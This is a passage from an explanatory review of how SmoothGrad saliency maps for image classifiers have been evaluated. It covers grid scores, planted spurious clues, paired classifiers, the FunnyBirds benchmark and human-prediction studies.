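Counting only positive values also affects the evaluation of SmoothGrad maps. If a boat lowers the "cat" score, a signed map can show this with negative values without being penalized. A map of absolute values, which Smilkov and colleagues preferred for photographs, would be penalized for showing the same effect because its values there would be positive.

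Noise affects this score, as it does the pictures that subtract one class's map from another's. Suppose the values in the correct tile average 1 and those in the other three tiles average 0, with random noise of standard deviation 2 everywhere. About half of the noise is positive and adds to the total in every tile, so the expected score is only about 0.37. Averaging 25 copies with independent noise reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.4 and raises the score to about 0.68, although the average difference between the correct tile and the others is still 1.

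An ordinary blur can have the same effect, because if neighbouring pixels have independent static, averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 5 × 5 square also reduces the standard deviation to 0.4. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared this kind of blur with SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients and on the gradient multiplied by the image. SmoothGrad used 15 copies and the best of several noise levels between 1% and 30%. Blurring the finished map gave significantly better grid scores in every case except the gradient multiplied by the image on a ResNet18.

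This result makes it hard to treat a better grid score as evidence of a better explanation. The blur adds no information about the classifier, because it requires no further calculation with it, yet in most cases it raised the score more than SmoothGrad did. The blur did worse on DiFull, a stricter version of the test in which the other tiles have no connection to the class score, because it spread some highlights across tile borders. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient, the version that Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye.

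### Asking people which class the map shows

Selvaraju and colleagues measured discriminativity in ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC by having crowd workers guess which of two categories a map depicted. The maps came from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet.

Even the best result, 61.23% correct answers with Guided Grad-CAM, is modest. If the workers recognised the class in some pictures and guessed in the rest, they recognised it in about 22% of the pictures. The study predates SmoothGrad, so it didn't measure how well people do with smoothed maps.

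The design is also a limited test of faithfulness. A program that printed the class name in the corner of the map would score 100% without showing which pixels the network relied on. If a network recognised sheep by the grass around them, a faithful map might highlight only the grass, leaving the workers unsure whether it showed "sheep" or "dog".

### Planting the answer in the training images

If researchers add a clue to the training images and know that the classifier depends on it, they can check whether the map highlights it. The clue is only part of what a correct map should highlight, unless the classifier has nothing else to use.

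*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* trained a classifier on images of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The classifier could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned to use the background. The paper used SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests, to compare the classifier's maps for 190 images with an ideal map that was bright on the background and dark on the animal. SmoothGrad scored 0.63 and the vanilla gradient 0.62, so smoothing made no clear difference.

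They also used a second reference map, which weighted the background according to what the method highlighted when the animal was absent. Both methods scored 0.83 on it. VarGrad ranked near the bottom on the first reference, with a score of 0.075, but at the top on the second, with 0.98. Its maps may have been mostly dark, which would make them very different from an evenly bright background but similar to another mostly dark map.

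Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on this dataset could achieve high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both together. The classifier may therefore have used the animals too, and if it did, a map that highlighted them was not wrong. Even a blank animal on a bright background can reveal the class, because its outline still has the shape of a dog. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* based its debugging test on the same study, so its good result for a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients may have the same weakness.

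Zhou and colleagues gave photographs of two bird species random labels, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They then altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network could do better than chance on new images only by detecting the alteration. They trained 100 networks this way and analysed the maps of the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy.

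The score was the share of the map's absolute values inside the altered region, which should have been close to 100%. SmoothGrad used 50 copies and 15% noise. None of the five methods tested, including SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient, consistently came close. SHAP, the best method, averaged 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, so an evenly bright map would have averaged 40%. For most methods and alterations, the share did not reliably rise during training as the networks became more accurate and so more dependent on the alteration.

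This is the clearest case in which the planted feature was the only useful one, but a low score does not always mean that the map would mislead someone. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of the image and has derivatives of 10, while every other pixel has a derivative of 0.2. Anyone would notice the watermark, because it is fifty times as bright as its surroundings. Yet it contains only 51% of the map's total, because the faint values elsewhere add up. A network can also have small derivatives at pixels that never change its answer, so the vanilla gradient could measure the network's sensitivity correctly and still score below 100%.

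In the same experiments, maps often marked a watermark when it was present, but were worse at marking the empty spot when the watermark's absence led the network to choose the other label. A heatmap has no obvious way to show that a corner matters because it is empty.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same picture

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for every combination. They trained one classifier to classify the object and another to classify the scene. A dog should be brighter in the object classifier's map than in the scene classifier's, so they could test the maps without specifying exactly how bright each pixel should be.

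Because every object appeared equally often in every scene, the scenery could not help the object classifier. Its accuracy was 91.1% on the combined pictures and fell to chance (9.7%) when the objects were removed. The scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly without the objects, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The pasted objects were therefore the only useful clue for the object classifier, and the scene classifier did not need them.

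SmoothGrad showed a larger contrast between the two classifiers than the vanilla gradient, although Grad-CAM did better than both. This is some of the best evidence that smoothing can make a map more informative about a particular model. But Yang and Kim rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, which may have increased SmoothGrad's contrast. Suppose the dog's average value is 2 for the object classifier and 1 for the scene classifier. If the maximum is 10 in both maps, the contrast is 0.1. If smoothing reduces the maximum to 4 without changing the averages, the contrast rises to 0.25.

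Their other tests favoured the vanilla gradient. One used only the scene classifier and compared each picture with and without the pasted object. The object mattered less to the classifier than the scenery it covered, so adding it should have made that region darker. Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient made the fewest mistakes. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed the classifier's scores. Most methods still made the dog's region much brighter in over 80% of the images, but Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient did not.

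Yang and Kim also varied how useful a dog was for recognising a scene. When dogs appeared in every bamboo forest but in no other scene, the classifier recognised 97% of the forests with the dog and still recognised 78% without it. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them lowered the accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM highlighted the dog less as it became less important, closely matching the change, while the SmoothGrad and vanilla maps changed much less.

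### When the map highlights a clue that the model ignores

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a clue in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a classifier relied on a clue, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes. They counted the classifier as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the clue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of clue and class.

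They then compared the maps with a reference in which only the tag was bright. The table shows the average SSIM for a classifier that relied on the tag and for one that did not:

| Images with a tag | Reliant, vanilla | Reliant, SmoothGrad | Normal, vanilla | Normal, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

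A useful method should score high in the middle two columns and low in the last two. SmoothGrad did this to some extent for the hand X-rays, but for the knees and dogs the differences were no larger than the sampling error. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted in a knee X-ray could not tell from the map whether the classifier was using the tag. This fits the earlier finding that even an untrained network's map can show edges, since a printed tag has many edges.

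Guided Backpropagation marked the tag best when the classifier used it, scoring 0.81 on the hand X-rays, but it also scored 0.61 when the classifier did not use the tag. It would have looked like the best choice in a study that tested only the classifier that used the tag. All the methods did poorly at showing when a classifier relied on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

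The bones were still visible, and a classifier that changes its answer when someone adds a tag may use the bones when there isn't one. The switching test therefore doesn't justify a reference map that gives all the credit to the tag. This makes the scores for classifiers that rely on the tag less reliable, but it doesn't affect the finding that maps highlight tags which a classifier ignores.

### Removing parts of an artificial bird

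*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The 50,000 training images included birds with missing parts, so the researchers could remove a beak and measure the effect on the network's score without showing it an unfamiliar kind of image.

To test discriminativity, they take a bird and pick two other species, one that shares, say, its beak and feet and another that shares its wings and tail. The map for each species should put more weight on the parts the bird shares with that species. They include an image only if removing those parts affects the scores as expected, which checks the assumption left untested in the monkey-and-spoon test.

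Different combinations of parts may be enough to identify a species. Hesse and colleagues allow for this by accepting any sufficient combination when they check whether a map is complete. But when they compare the brightness of each part in the map with the effect of removing it, they assume the parts act separately, which may not be true of a real network.

They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, but none included SmoothGrad. They found that taking the absolute values of Integrated Gradients slightly improved completeness but made the maps less discriminative, and they suggest that negative values help to identify regions that don't belong to the class. If the same is true of SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues may have made their maps less discriminative by taking absolute values to get clearer pictures.

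### Do the maps help people predict the classifier?

Colin and colleagues tested whether people who had studied a classifier's maps could predict its answers on new images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks, with around 30 people per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The new images came without maps, so participants could not simply read the answer from a map.

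One group saw no maps during training. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually prominent areas without using the classifier. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped:

| Task | No use of the classifier | Vanilla | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a classifier that uses the background | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
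| Two families of leaves | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

In the husky task, people who had seen SmoothGrad maps were right 78.0% of the time in the last round, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. This is encouraging for smoothing because the useful information was in the background, where a visually coherent map would have no highlights. The control group did slightly worse than the group without maps, so the improvement did not come merely from having an extra picture.

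SmoothGrad also helped with the leaves, but no more than the vanilla gradient did. SmoothGrad was the only method that gave a statistically significant improvement in both tasks, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful method they tested. But Grad-CAM has a higher average across the table, so "most consistent" would describe SmoothGrad better. The researchers compared each method with the group that saw no maps, so their results do not establish that SmoothGrad is better than the vanilla gradient, even for the huskies.

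No method helped people predict when the classifier would confuse the two foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which regions the classifier relies on, but not which features in them. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, colour or texture made the difference. Across the tasks, the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Scores from a deletion test, by contrast, predicted a method's usefulness poorly.

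Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study tested a different task, deciding whether to trust a classifier. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 ("definitely not" ready to use) to 5 ("definitely"). For the classifier that relied on a planted clue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad median was still 3 when the researchers warned people that there might be such a clue. SmoothGrad made people less confident in the faulty classifier, but a typical participant did not reject it.

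This is a less clear rejection than the median rating of 2 in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. That study had only 54 participants, and they relied mainly on the classifier's answers rather than the maps when they judged several other kinds of fault. It also provides a rare indication of how coherent the maps look to people who did not help invent them. For the normal classifier, 40% of participants said the SmoothGrad map highlighted the part they expected, compared with 30% for the vanilla gradient. Smilkov and colleagues would have predicted a difference in this direction, but with so few participants it is weak evidence.

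### Which test answers which question?

One way to compare these tests is to ask how they would treat a program that outlines the most prominent object and never consults the classifier:

| Test | Could the program do well? | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object outline or pointing game | Yes | Whether the classifier used the object |
| Grid of photographs | No, it highlights every tile | Whether the map improved or only lost its grain |
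| Guessing the class | No, it draws the same map for both classes | Whether the classifier used the object that people recognised |
| Random labels and a planted clue | Only if the clue is prominent | Whether the method would find clues in ordinary photographs |
| Two classifiers, same picture | No, it draws the same map for both | How bright the object should be |
| Predicting the classifier | Unlikely, since a similar control did not help | Whether the map is right about any one image |

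The tests that rule out this program all change something other than the method: the class, the classifier or the image that a person judges. The 200-photograph comparison kept all three fixed.

Anyone planning to use SmoothGrad on a real classifier can try one of these tests first. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a similar network that must use a known feature, then checking whether the planned method highlights that feature. A hospital could train this network on X-rays with random labels, after adding a small tag to the X-rays in one label group. It should also draw maps of tagged X-rays for a network that ignores the tag. If the tag is equally bright in both networks' maps, a bright tag in the real classifier's map is not evidence that the classifier uses it.
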